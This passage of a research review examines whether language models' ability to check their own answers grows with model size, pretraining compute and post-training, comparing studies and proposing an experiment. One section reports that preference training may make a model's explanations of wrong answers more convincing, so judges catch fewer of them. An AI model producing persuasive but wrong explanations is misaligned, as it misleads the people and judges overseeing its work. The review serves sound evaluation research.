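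Post-training doesn't always shrink the gap, however. On Sudoku, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained more from filtering after instruction tuning than before it.

### Verifier gain across 37 models

Lu and colleagues compared 21 post-trained and 16 base models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The nine tasks included Sudoku, 3SAT, matrix multiplication, two sets of mathematics problems, and questions on common sense, science and social science. The models reasoned in writing both when solving problems and when judging answers. They judged their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models in other families.

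Their measure, verifier gain, applies the formula for the GV-gap on a single question to the pooled answers to all the problems. A verifier that only recognises easy problems can therefore score well on it.

Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain by pairing 12 models as solver and verifier in all 144 combinations. Each solver tried a problem up to ten times, stopping when the verifier accepted an answer. The actual improvement correlated with verifier gain, more strongly with ten attempts than with three. This supports using verifier gain to compare pairs of models, but a correlation can't show that the predicted gains are the right size.

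### Larger verifiers are more accurate but not more useful to themselves

Verification accuracy consistently improved with model size, and larger models rejected fewer correct answers. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers changed less regularly with size and often rose. When models checked their own answers, better solvers accepted wrong ones more often and gained no more from checking than weaker solvers did. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from a different family.

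*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* cites this study for the claim that self-verification doesn't naturally improve with scale. That claim is too broad, because the judgments did become more accurate with scale, although the gain from them didn't improve.

A model can judge its answers more accurately than another model and still have a smaller verifier gain. Suppose a small model solves half of the problems and accepts 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. It judges 65% of its answers correctly, and its verifier gain is 13.6 points. A larger model solves 90% of the problems and accepts 98% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. It judges 91% of its answers correctly, but its gain is only 2.6 points. As a share of the room for improvement, the two gains are almost equal, at 27% and 26%.

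Lu and colleagues say their results appear to contradict the trend in base models, and suggest this is because Song and colleagues used older model families. They point out that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also gained more from self-verification than the newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did. The difference in measures probably explains part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues found their trend only in the relative gap. Verifier gain is an absolute number of points, and the absolute GV-gap didn't rise steadily in base models either.

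The choice of measure is unlikely to explain all of it. Qwen3 and DeepSeek had minimal gains on average over nine tasks, and they still made many errors on some of those tasks. Dividing a gain close to zero by the remaining errors would not make it large.

### Why reasoning models gain little

Lu and colleagues explain the small gain by saying that reasoning models already check their work while solving. Their evidence is how often phrases such as "wait" appear in the solutions, but such a phrase doesn't show that the model found or fixed a mistake. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* cites analyses in which most such apparent checks had little effect on the final answer. If those analyses are right, the checks made during solving can't remove many errors, and the small gain must have another cause.

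A plausible explanation is that a model tends to accept the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Lu and colleagues used numerical summaries of the text to compare solutions from 12 post-trained models. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. When the solver and verifier came from different model families, greater similarity also went with a smaller verifier gain. A second measure of similarity, based on how probable the verifier found the solver's text, gave the same result for these cross-family pairs.

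The analysis left out self-verification, where the similarity is greatest, so applying its result there is an extrapolation. But the result fits the tendency of the better solvers to accept their own wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a strong bias towards acceptance on a very different task, answering questions about medical images. Across six models and five datasets, 48.5% of the verdicts were wrong, and the verifiers accepted 71.0% of the incorrect answers.

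Lu and colleagues limited each output to 8,192 tokens and discarded solutions without a final answer in the required format, which may also have lowered the gains they measured for reasoning models. These models are most likely to reach the limit on hard problems, so discarding those attempts could leave the verifier with fewer mistakes to catch.

### Before and after post-training

Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions. Post-training improved problem-solving by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The post-trained models rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their wrong ones, and their gain from self-verification fell. Their gain from verifying other model families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

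So post-training doesn't seem to have damaged the general ability to verify. Self-verification gain probably fell because the generator changed as well. It made fewer mistakes, and the same model may have found the remaining ones harder to recognise. A strong reasoning model would therefore be more useful for verifying another model family's answers than its own.

The comparison can't show how much of this comes from reinforcement learning, because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, and Lu and colleagues used the same instruction-style prompts for every model. They found that the Llama 3 base models solved few problems because the question-and-answer format was unfamiliar to them. Some of Qwen3's large improvement may also come from learning the format. Song and colleagues gave their base models four solved examples, so this is less of a problem in their study.

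### Parameter count in small models

Phalod finds no simple relation between parameter count and self-verification in his five models, although the larger of the two Qwen2.5 models did better. If the models used self-verification to choose which ARC-Challenge questions to answer and kept their error rates at or below 10%, the 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer 9.6% of the questions and the 7-billion-parameter model could answer 46.3%.

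Part of that increase reflects the larger model's higher accuracy. Phalod also tried using the total log-probability of the chosen option as a score, which needs no second prompt. This gave 9.4% for the smaller model and 33.4% for the larger one. By this measure, the extra check was barely worth making at 1.5 billion parameters but clearly useful at 7 billion.

Across families, model size was a poor predictor of how well models checked their own answers. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had an AUROC of 0.759 on ARC-Challenge, compared with 0.463 for the larger DeepSeek distillation. Phalod warns that there were too few model sizes per family to support a scaling law. The DeepSeek comparison is also a weak test of reasoning models, because every model had to give its verdict in a single token, without reasoning first.

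### The selection shortfall on competition mathematics

A model may fail to choose a correct answer even when one is among its samples. The selection shortfall measures how often this happens: it is the share of questions with at least one correct sample, minus the share where the model picks a correct one.

Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* measured how well models pick out their own correct solutions, using 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose whole-number answers are easy to grade. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem and picked one. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least one correct solution for 47 problems (54.7%) and picked a correct one for 36 (41.9%). On the other 11 (12.8%), it picked a wrong solution even though it had written a correct one.

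Jain reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of the possible gain from sampling, and Gemini-3.5-flash 43%. If that gain is measured from the accuracy of a single solution, the first figure implies that GPT-5.4-mini answered correctly about 35% of the time. Perfect selection would then add about 20 points, and the model's own selection added about 7. These percentages can't be compared directly with the relative GV-gap, which divides by the distance to 100% accuracy. By that measure, the same 7 points would be only about 11%.

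Jain's claim is that the shortfall widens as models become better generators, because the stronger of the two has the larger shortfall. The abstract doesn't name the stronger generator. The answer matters, because

selection shortfall = possible gain × (1 − share recovered)

If Gemini is the stronger generator, its shortfall must be more than 12.8 points. Since it recovers 43% of the possible gain, that gain must be over 22 points. Gemini would then be better at selection in relative terms, and its shortfall would be larger only because it had more correct answers to find. If GPT-5.4-mini is the stronger generator, it is worse at selection on both measures, with the larger shortfall and the smaller recovered share.

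The difference in recovered share is too small to support much of a conclusion in either case. GPT-5.4-mini's possible gain of 20 points is about 17 problems, so a difference of seven percentage points in the share recovered is little more than one problem. The larger finding, that the model missed 11 problems where it had a correct solution available, is much more robust.

A stronger verifier from the other family modestly raised the accuracy of the selected answers, by 3.5 points (three problems), while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems). Majority voting didn't solve the problem either, because the sampled answers were too varied. The stronger verifier's gain is at least consistent with the cross-family gains that Lu and colleagues found.

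None of these results can show a trend with pretraining compute. OpenAI and Google haven't disclosed the compute for these models, which also differ in training data, architecture and post-training. Even if the figures were public, two data points would be too few to establish a trend. A proper test would need to compare several models from one family with known compute and report both the shortfall and the share recovered.

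### Frontier models judging their own code

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tests self-verification on a particularly difficult kind of mistake, programs that pass the available tests but are still wrong. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro distinguished their own programs of this kind from correct ones with AUROCs of 0.617 and 0.639, slightly better than guessing (0.5).

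Both did better with wrong programs that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had written, reaching 0.894 and 0.786. The much smaller model made different mistakes, which may have been easier to spot, as smaller models' mistakes were in Anthropic's P(True) experiments. The study warns against treating the difference as an estimate of the effect of judging one's own answers.

If a filter has already removed every program that fails a test, only subtle errors remain for the verifier to find. A low AUROC on those errors doesn't mean that the model would do badly on a random sample of its programs. The study also covers only two models, too few to support conclusions about frontier models in general.

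### Separating reinforcement learning from pretraining

Released models usually differ in pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning length all at once. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* isolates the effect of reinforcement learning by training copies of the same model in two ways. It uses instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and mathematics problems with known answers.

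Generation training rewarded the model for solving problems correctly. Verification training also had the model write solutions, but rewarded it only for judging correctly whether they were right. Both ran for 1,000 steps with the same algorithm. The next table shows how accurately each model then judged solutions by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation.

| Qwen2.5 model | Before this training | After generation training | After verification training |
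|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

These scores have the advantage that every model judged the same solutions, though they don't measure self-verification. Before verification training, the larger models did better. The training reduced the difference between the smallest and largest models from 18.9 points to 7.2, and the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model outscored the untrained 3-billion-parameter one. A short period of targeted training could evidently supply much of what the smaller models lacked.

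That practice took little compute compared with pretraining. The verification run needed about a million solutions and a million judgments. Even if every one had reached the 10,240-token limit, they would total about 21 billion tokens, while pretraining typically uses trillions. So two models with almost the same total compute can differ greatly in how well they check answers, depending on what their post-training rewarded.

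The evidence on self-verification comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which did not get better at judging its own answers during generation training, even though it was learning to solve the same problems. The researchers also tested whether adding its verdicts to a majority vote over its sampled answers improved accuracy. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Training of the 1.5B model | AIME25 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
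|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| Generation | 0.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| Verification | +3.4 | +1.2 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

The verdicts helped only after verification training, and not by much. AIME25 has just 30 problems, so the gain there is a single problem.

The claim that getting better at generating solutions doesn't make a model better at verifying them is less certain for larger models. Training the 7-billion-parameter model to generate solutions improved its judgment of the DeepSeek solutions by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training it to verify. Generation training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's majority-vote accuracy on MATH500 only from 52.2% to 54.2%, so there may have been little improvement to carry over to verification.

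Transfer from judging answers to solving problems was more consistent than the reverse. Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. Across six benchmarks, the models trained to judge had an average accuracy of 21.7% at 1.5 billion parameters, 29.5% at 3 billion and 38.4% at 7 billion, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the models trained to solve. Alternating between the two kinds of training did slightly better than training only to solve at all three sizes.

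One reason might be that learning to judge helps a model notice mistakes while solving a problem. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue them. The model with verification training reached the right answer significantly more often than the other two, while generation training helped only slightly.

*Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* combines the two goals in a single reinforcement learning run. It reports better problem-solving and further gains when the models check their own samples. The starting models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, so the improvement again came from reinforcement learning, with pretraining fixed.

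Size may also affect how much a model improves from such training. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), Qwen models learned from their own verdicts on the test problems, without correct labels. The share of problems they solved at least once in several attempts rose more at 4 and 8 billion parameters than at 0.6 and 1.7 billion, where scores on some benchmarks fell slightly. The paper attributes the difference to the larger models' stronger reasoning and verification. But the comparison measures problem-solving after training, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from better verdicts.

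### Longer reasoning

Reasoning for longer can improve a model's checks even if its weights stay the same. This effect is distinct from that of reinforcement learning, which often also makes a model's reasoning longer. Better judgment doesn't have to come with longer solutions, however. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* used an average of 4,458 tokens per problem after generation training and 1,152 after verification training, with almost the same accuracy.

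These figures describe the length of the solutions, not of the checks. To measure the effect of longer checks, researchers could have one post-trained model judge the same set of its own answers with limits of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. Repeating this with models of several sizes would show whether larger models gain more from the extra reasoning or are just better verifiers at every length.

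## What the experiments share, and whether pretraining compute explains the gains

Larger models are often better at judging their own answers, but the experiments that found this compared models that differed in more than pretraining compute. The table lists the main experiments and one in which pretraining stayed fixed.

| Experiment | Models | What varied | Task | Format of the check | Measure | Direction |
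|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues, P(True) | Four base models, 0.8B to 52B | Parameters | Trivia, missing words, arithmetic, mathematics, code | Probability of "True" | AUROC | Rises with size |
| Kadavath and colleagues, P(IK) | The same four | Parameters | Arithmetic, missing words, code | Score from the question alone | AUROC | Generally rises |
| Song and colleagues, mathematics | Seven base families | Parameters, sometimes tokens | GSM8K, MATH | Reasoning, then a score | Relative GV-gap | Rises, but the absolute gap has no clear trend |
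| Song and colleagues, facts | Six base families | Parameters, sometimes tokens | Natural Questions | Probability of "Correct" | GV-gap | Near zero at every size |
| Song and colleagues, puzzles | Six base families | Parameters, sometimes tokens | 4×4 Sudoku | Reasoning, then a verdict | GV-gap | Large in only two of the biggest models |
| Jiang and colleagues | Base Llama-2 and Llama-3 | Parameters | TriviaQA | Picking from a list | Gain over a random pick | Rises slightly, to at most 3.2 points |
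| Lu and colleagues | 21 post-trained models | Parameters, tokens, post-training | Nine tasks | Reasoning, then a verdict | Verifier gain | No consistent rise, though verdicts get more accurate |
| *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* | Three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models | Later training only | Mathematics | Verdict on a solution | Accuracy of verdicts | Rises with training in verification |

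The clearest gains come from base models in the same family, on tasks where a program can grade the final answer. Four of the five papers used GSM8K, so any peculiarity of that benchmark would affect much of the evidence.

### How much comes from better answers

A larger model's relative GV-gap can rise just because it answers more questions correctly, even if its verifier still accepts the same share t of correct answers and the same share f of wrong ones. If the generator's accuracy is a, the odds that an answer is correct are a/(1 − a). Filtering changes these odds to ta/((1 − a)f), which multiplies them by r = t/f. The verifier affects the gain only through r. A filter that accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones gives the same generator the same gain as one that accepts 45% and 30%, because r is 1.5 for both.

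One of Anthropic's main results, from Kadavath and colleagues, is that keeping only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5 raised accuracy more in larger models. The gain from such a filter can grow even if the verifier doesn't improve. If accuracy rises from 2% to 20% and r stays at 1.5, the gain grows from 1 point to 7.

The odds also give a rough way to remove the effect of accuracy. Song and colleagues don't report r, but dividing the odds of a correct answer after filtering by the odds before gives an estimate of it. The next table does this for their GSM8K results, with each family's models in order of size. For the largest Qwen-2 model's score, it uses the 2.28-point gap reported elsewhere in the paper instead of the probable misprint.

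| Family | Estimated r, score format | Estimated r, probability format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 | 1.00, 1.04, 1.09, 1.08, 1.08, 1.09, 1.14 | 0.86, 1.13, 1.20, 1.35, 0.79, 0.91, 1.31 |
| Qwen-2 | 1.03, 1.12, 1.12, 1.17 | 1.18, 1.24, 1.32, 1.18 |
| Llama-2 | 1.02, 1.06, 1.15 | 1.22, 1.20, 1.22 |
| Llama-3 | 1.09, 1.15 | 1.24, 1.29 |
| Llama-3.1 | 1.09, 1.15 | 1.20, 1.44 |
| Yi-1.5 | 1.08, 1.17, 1.17 | 1.19, 1.39, 1.42 |

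With the score format, r is higher in the largest model than in the smallest in all six families, so better answers don't seem to explain the whole trend. The rise is modest, though, and r hardly changes between the 4B and 32B Qwen-1.5 models. An r of 1.09 would fit a filter that accepts 98% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. At an r of 1.15, the filter might still accept 98% of correct answers but only 85% of wrong ones.

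In the probability format, by contrast, Llama-2's relative GV-gap rises from 2.5% to 9.5% across the three models while r stays at about 1.2, so higher accuracy can account for nearly all of the rise. r is also the same for the smallest and largest Qwen-2 models, but it clearly increases in Llama-3.1 and Yi-1.5.

These estimates treat every question as equally hard, which tends to make r too low. Suppose a model always gets a quarter of the questions right, always gets another quarter wrong, and is right half the time on the rest. A filter with an r of 1.5 can't change the results on the first two groups, so it raises overall accuracy only from 50% to 55%, and the estimate from the overall figures would be 1.22 instead of 1.5. If larger models answer more questions the same way every time, the table understates their improvement.

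The score format could also overstate how much larger models improve at telling answers apart. A stricter filter often has a higher r even without such an improvement, so larger models might do better under this format partly because they give fewer tens.

### Changing only the generator or only the verifier

When a model judges its own answers, moving to a larger model changes both the answers and the judge. Song and colleagues separated these effects in the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families by changing only the generator or only the verifier. They used the score and probability formats. The GV-gap grew with the verifier's pretraining compute and shrank with the generator's.

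The result with a fixed generator is the best evidence here that verification improves with size. Every verifier checks the same answers, so differences in the answers or their initial accuracy can't explain why the larger verifiers gain more.

The result with a fixed verifier is harder to interpret for Qwen-2, because its generators' accuracy runs from 26% to 82% and the GV-gap shrinks at high accuracy, where there is less left to gain. But the Llama-2 generators are right only 12%, 22% and 48% of the time. A verifier with an r of 1.5 would gain 4.9 points on the smallest model's answers and 10.1 on the largest's. The measured gap shrank instead, so the larger models' mistakes were evidently harder to catch.

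These two effects could explain why r stays flat for Llama-2 in the probability format. The larger models may be better verifiers, but their own mistakes may also be harder to spot, and the two changes may roughly cancel out.

In Anthropic's AUROC results, larger models were better verifiers and smaller models' answers were easier to judge. These results support both halves of this explanation, although they pool different questions.

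*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found a similar pattern in models fine-tuned to write critiques. People rated larger models' critiques as more helpful, even when each model criticised its own answers and the larger models' answers were harder to criticise. Larger models could also use critiques to improve their answers. But even the best model's critiques were helpful much less often than human ones. This is only indirect evidence about self-verification, because a critique can help a person even if the model would give the wrong verdict on the answer.

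*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also finds that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. The same three judges (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) assessed answers from seven models on five benchmarks, seeing each answer with the model's written explanation. The score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't do well just by accepting every answer from a model that was usually right.

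On all five benchmarks, the most accurate models tended to be among the hardest to judge, and the judges had trouble mainly with wrong answers. Three of the models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and the other four were frontier models from different developers, so the comparison can't show whether pretraining compute caused the difference.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the same models at different stages of post-training, which keeps pretraining fixed. For the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3.1, they examined wrong GSM8K answers that a judge had accepted without seeing the explanation. With the explanation, the judges caught 71.7% of these after Tulu had trained on example answers, but only 60.2% after it had also trained on preferences between answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes explanations of wrong answers more convincing. A generator's mistakes can therefore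 become harder to spot without more pretraining.

Self-verification improves with size only if a model's skill at checking answers grows faster than the difficulty of detecting its own mistakes. This may be why Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were more useful for checking answers from other model families but less useful for checking their own.

### Compute, parameters and training tokens

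With a fixed generator, larger verifiers do better, but the results don't show that compute is the reason. The models in Anthropic's set were all trained on the same number of tokens as each other, and so were the Llama-2 models, so the extra parameters could explain the gains just as well as the extra compute.

Comparing Llama-2 with Llama-3 separates the two a little. Meta trained Llama-2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on about 15 trillion. The table gives the GSM8K results under the score format.

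| Model | Compute (10²³ FLOPs) | Accuracy | GV-gap (points) | Relative GV-gap | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.84 | 11.6% | 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.02 |
| Llama-3 8B | 7.2 | 45.7% | 2.10 | 6.2% | 1.09 |
| Llama-2 70B | 8.4 | 48.4% | 3.44 | 12.2% | 1.15 |
| Llama-3 70B | 63 | 74.2% | 2.59 | 13.2% | 1.15 |

Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 70B took similar amounts of compute to pretrain and solve almost the same share of problems, but Llama-2 70B's relative GV-gap is twice as large. Their plain GV-gaps differ by 1.34 points, which is much too large to be sampling noise if the standard errors are similar to those for Qwen-1.5. So compute and accuracy together don't determine how much a model gains from checking its answers.

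Llama-2 70B also does better than Llama-3 with the yes/no format (13.8% against 8.5%) and in the tournament (18.6% against 12.6%). With the probability format, when the filter keeps the top fifth of answers, the two models do about equally well (9.5% and 9.6%). One possible reason is that the extra parameters help a model reason through a check more than they help it give an immediate verdict. But Llama-3 also differs from Llama-2 in its training data and other details, so comparing a single pair of models isn't enough to establish this.

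Extra training tokens have a less consistent effect. For the two smaller models, r rises from 1.02 to 1.09 with longer training. For the two 70-billion-parameter models, it stays at 1.15, even though accuracy rises by 26 points. With the yes/no format, however, r rises from 1.17 to 1.24 for the 70-billion-parameter models, which suggests that parameter count is not the only factor.

Compute also does not reliably predict accuracy or relative GV-gap across developers. Qwen-1.5 4B was trained with about one-twelfth as much compute as Llama-3 8B, but its accuracy (50.2%) and relative GV-gap (6.9%) are both slightly higher.

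### What training checkpoints can show

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during pretraining. Comparing checkpoints of one model keeps the parameter count and architecture fixed while compute increases. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* to study how well models generate answers. They tested up to eight checkpoints of each of the eight Pythia models on 128 GSM8K problems. The models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens.

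They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and fitted the curve

−ln(pass@k) = E + B / Cᵅ

where C is pretraining compute and E, B and α are constants for each k. The curve followed the results moderately well. To test its predictions, Schaeffer and colleagues left out the most expensive models and used cheaper ones to forecast the largest. The forecasts were reliable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the largest model's compute.

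A second equation, with separate terms for parameters and tokens, fitted the whole range of checkpoints more closely but did not forecast the largest model much better. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that the compute-only curve follows from the second equation if every compute budget is split optimally between parameters and tokens. Models with a poor split do worse than the curve predicts, so two models with the same compute can perform differently even at generation.

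This work doesn't measure verification, but it affects how the trend in the relative GV-gap should be interpreted. If r stays constant, the relative GV-gap rises with accuracy, so a smooth rise in accuracy with compute would produce a smooth rise in the relative gap too. A smooth rise in the relative gap is therefore weak evidence that verification improved.

How much a verifier can help also changes with compute. A perfect verifier choosing among k answers would have an accuracy of pass@k. In the fitted curves, α rises from 0.12 for one attempt to about 0.33 for 10,000, so pass@k depends more steeply on compute when there are more attempts. A GV-gap can therefore change because the samples contain more correct answers, even if the verifier is no better at finding them.

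Pythia would be a poor choice for measuring self-verification on GSM8K. Its largest model took 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs to train, less than Qwen-1.5 1.8B did, and that model had a relative GV-gap of only 3.1%. Song and colleagues also report that Pythia models gained nothing from nearly all methods of checking their own answers.

The OLMo models are a better choice. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists 18 checkpoints from the base version of OLMo 2 7B and 21 from the first training stage of OLMo 3. Fully pretraining OLMo 2 7B took about as much compute as pretraining Qwen-1.5 7B, whose GV-gap was easy to measure.

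Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves the model, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run is likely to be worse than a finished model trained with the same compute. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that finished models would probably have improved their results. Developers may also change the training data in later stages, so checkpoints should be compared only within one stage.

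### Following the format and learning to check

Part of the trend in the score format probably comes from larger models writing better checks. Llama-2 7B and 70B both have an r of 1.22 in the probability format, but in the score format r is 1.02 for the 7B model and 1.15 for the 70B model. However, better writing can't easily explain why r rises for Llama-3.1 and Yi-1.5 in the probability format, where the model doesn't have to write a justification.

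A more serious alternative to the compute explanation is that the models that improved saw more examples of checking in pretraining. Some pretraining text shows people marking solutions or finding mistakes, and one developer's data may contain much more of it than another's. This might also explain why Llama-3.1 70B gained on Sudoku and Llama-3 70B didn't. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* shows that direct practice can make even small models much better at checking their own solutions, with very little compute.

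Exposure to worked checks is less likely to explain a trend within one model family if the models learned from similar text. Larger models might still learn more from the same examples, and longer training provides more of them. Compute would then help partly by letting a model learn from more checks, and the same compute spent on text without worked checks could produce a much smaller gain.

### Contamination, small families and chosen cut-offs

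Some models may have seen benchmark questions and answers during training, which is called contamination. GSM8K has been public since 2021, before any of the models in Song and colleagues' seven families were released. If larger models memorise more of it, they could recognise correct answers without checking the reasoning, which would make verification seem to improve more than it does. But contamination can also shrink the GV-gap, because if a model always recites the right answer, filtering its answers can't raise accuracy.

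Lu and colleagues suspected something similar with AIME, a mathematics competition. It was an outlier in their comparison of tasks, possibly because some models had been trained on similar problems during post-training. For the older experiments, the best reply to this concern is that Kadavath and colleagues generated their arithmetic problems with a program, which makes memorised solutions less likely. They report that self-verification improved with model size in almost all cases. For GSM8K, problems written after the models were trained would be a stronger test.

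Each family has too few models to establish the shape of the trend, but chance is a poor explanation for its direction. Across the six families, the relative GV-gap measured with the score format falls only once between one model and the next larger one in its family. If the gap were unrelated to size, every order of the models within a family would be equally likely, and the probability of at most one fall would be about 1 in 120,000. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 are closely related, so the families are not fully independent, but the probability is still about 1 in 60,000 without Llama-3.1. This calculation supports a link between the gap and model size, but it can't separate the effect of parameter count from that of compute.

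Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results can exaggerate the gain, but it makes little difference to the trend under the score format. Song and colleagues applied the same cut-off to every model. The gain increases in 14 of the 15 steps between neighbouring model sizes with a cut-off of 8, and in 13 with a cut-off of 9.

The choice of format matters more, because the conjecture covers only formats that show scaling. Researchers could test the conjecture more strictly by using one model family to choose the format and cut-off, then checking the prediction on families they haven't looked at.

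### An experiment that would isolate compute

Researchers could separate the effects of compute and model size by training several models with the same compute but different numbers of parameters. The table shows one possible design, with the number of training tokens each model would need.

| Parameters | 10²¹ FLOPs | 10²² FLOPs | 10²³ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 167 billion | 1.7 trillion | 16.7 trillion |
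| 3 billion | 56 billion | 556 billion | 5.6 trillion |
| 10 billion | 17 billion | 167 billion | 1.7 trillion |

All nine models would use the same architecture and text mixture, and each would complete its own learning-rate schedule. Training them would take about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOPs in total, roughly 40% of the compute used to train Llama-2 70B.

The models would then write several answers to each new problem, and some problems would be easy enough for the weakest models to solve occasionally. Every model would judge the same pool of answers from all nine generators, as well as its own answers. Results on the shared pool would compare how well the models verify identical answers, and results on their own answers would show how much of that ability carries over to self-verification.

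The main measure should be how often a verifier scores a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question. Researchers would fix the format of the check and any cut-off in advance, then briefly train every model on that format.

If compute determines how well models verify, the three models in each column should judge the shared pool about equally well. If parameter count matters more, the 10-billion-parameter model should do better than the 1-billion-parameter model despite using the same pretraining compute. Researchers could also test whether models that solve a similar share of the problems verify equally well, regardless of how they reached that accuracy.

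Researchers could run a pilot with far less compute by using Pythia's released checkpoints. The 12-billion-parameter model had used about 5.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs by step 33,000 of 143,000, almost exactly what the 2.8-billion-parameter model used over its whole run. Researchers could compare these two checkpoints on questions easy enough for Pythia, such as one-digit sums or well-known facts. The larger model would be at a disadvantage because its learning rate was still high at that point. If it still checked its answers better, that would suggest that parameter count matters beyond its contribution to compute.
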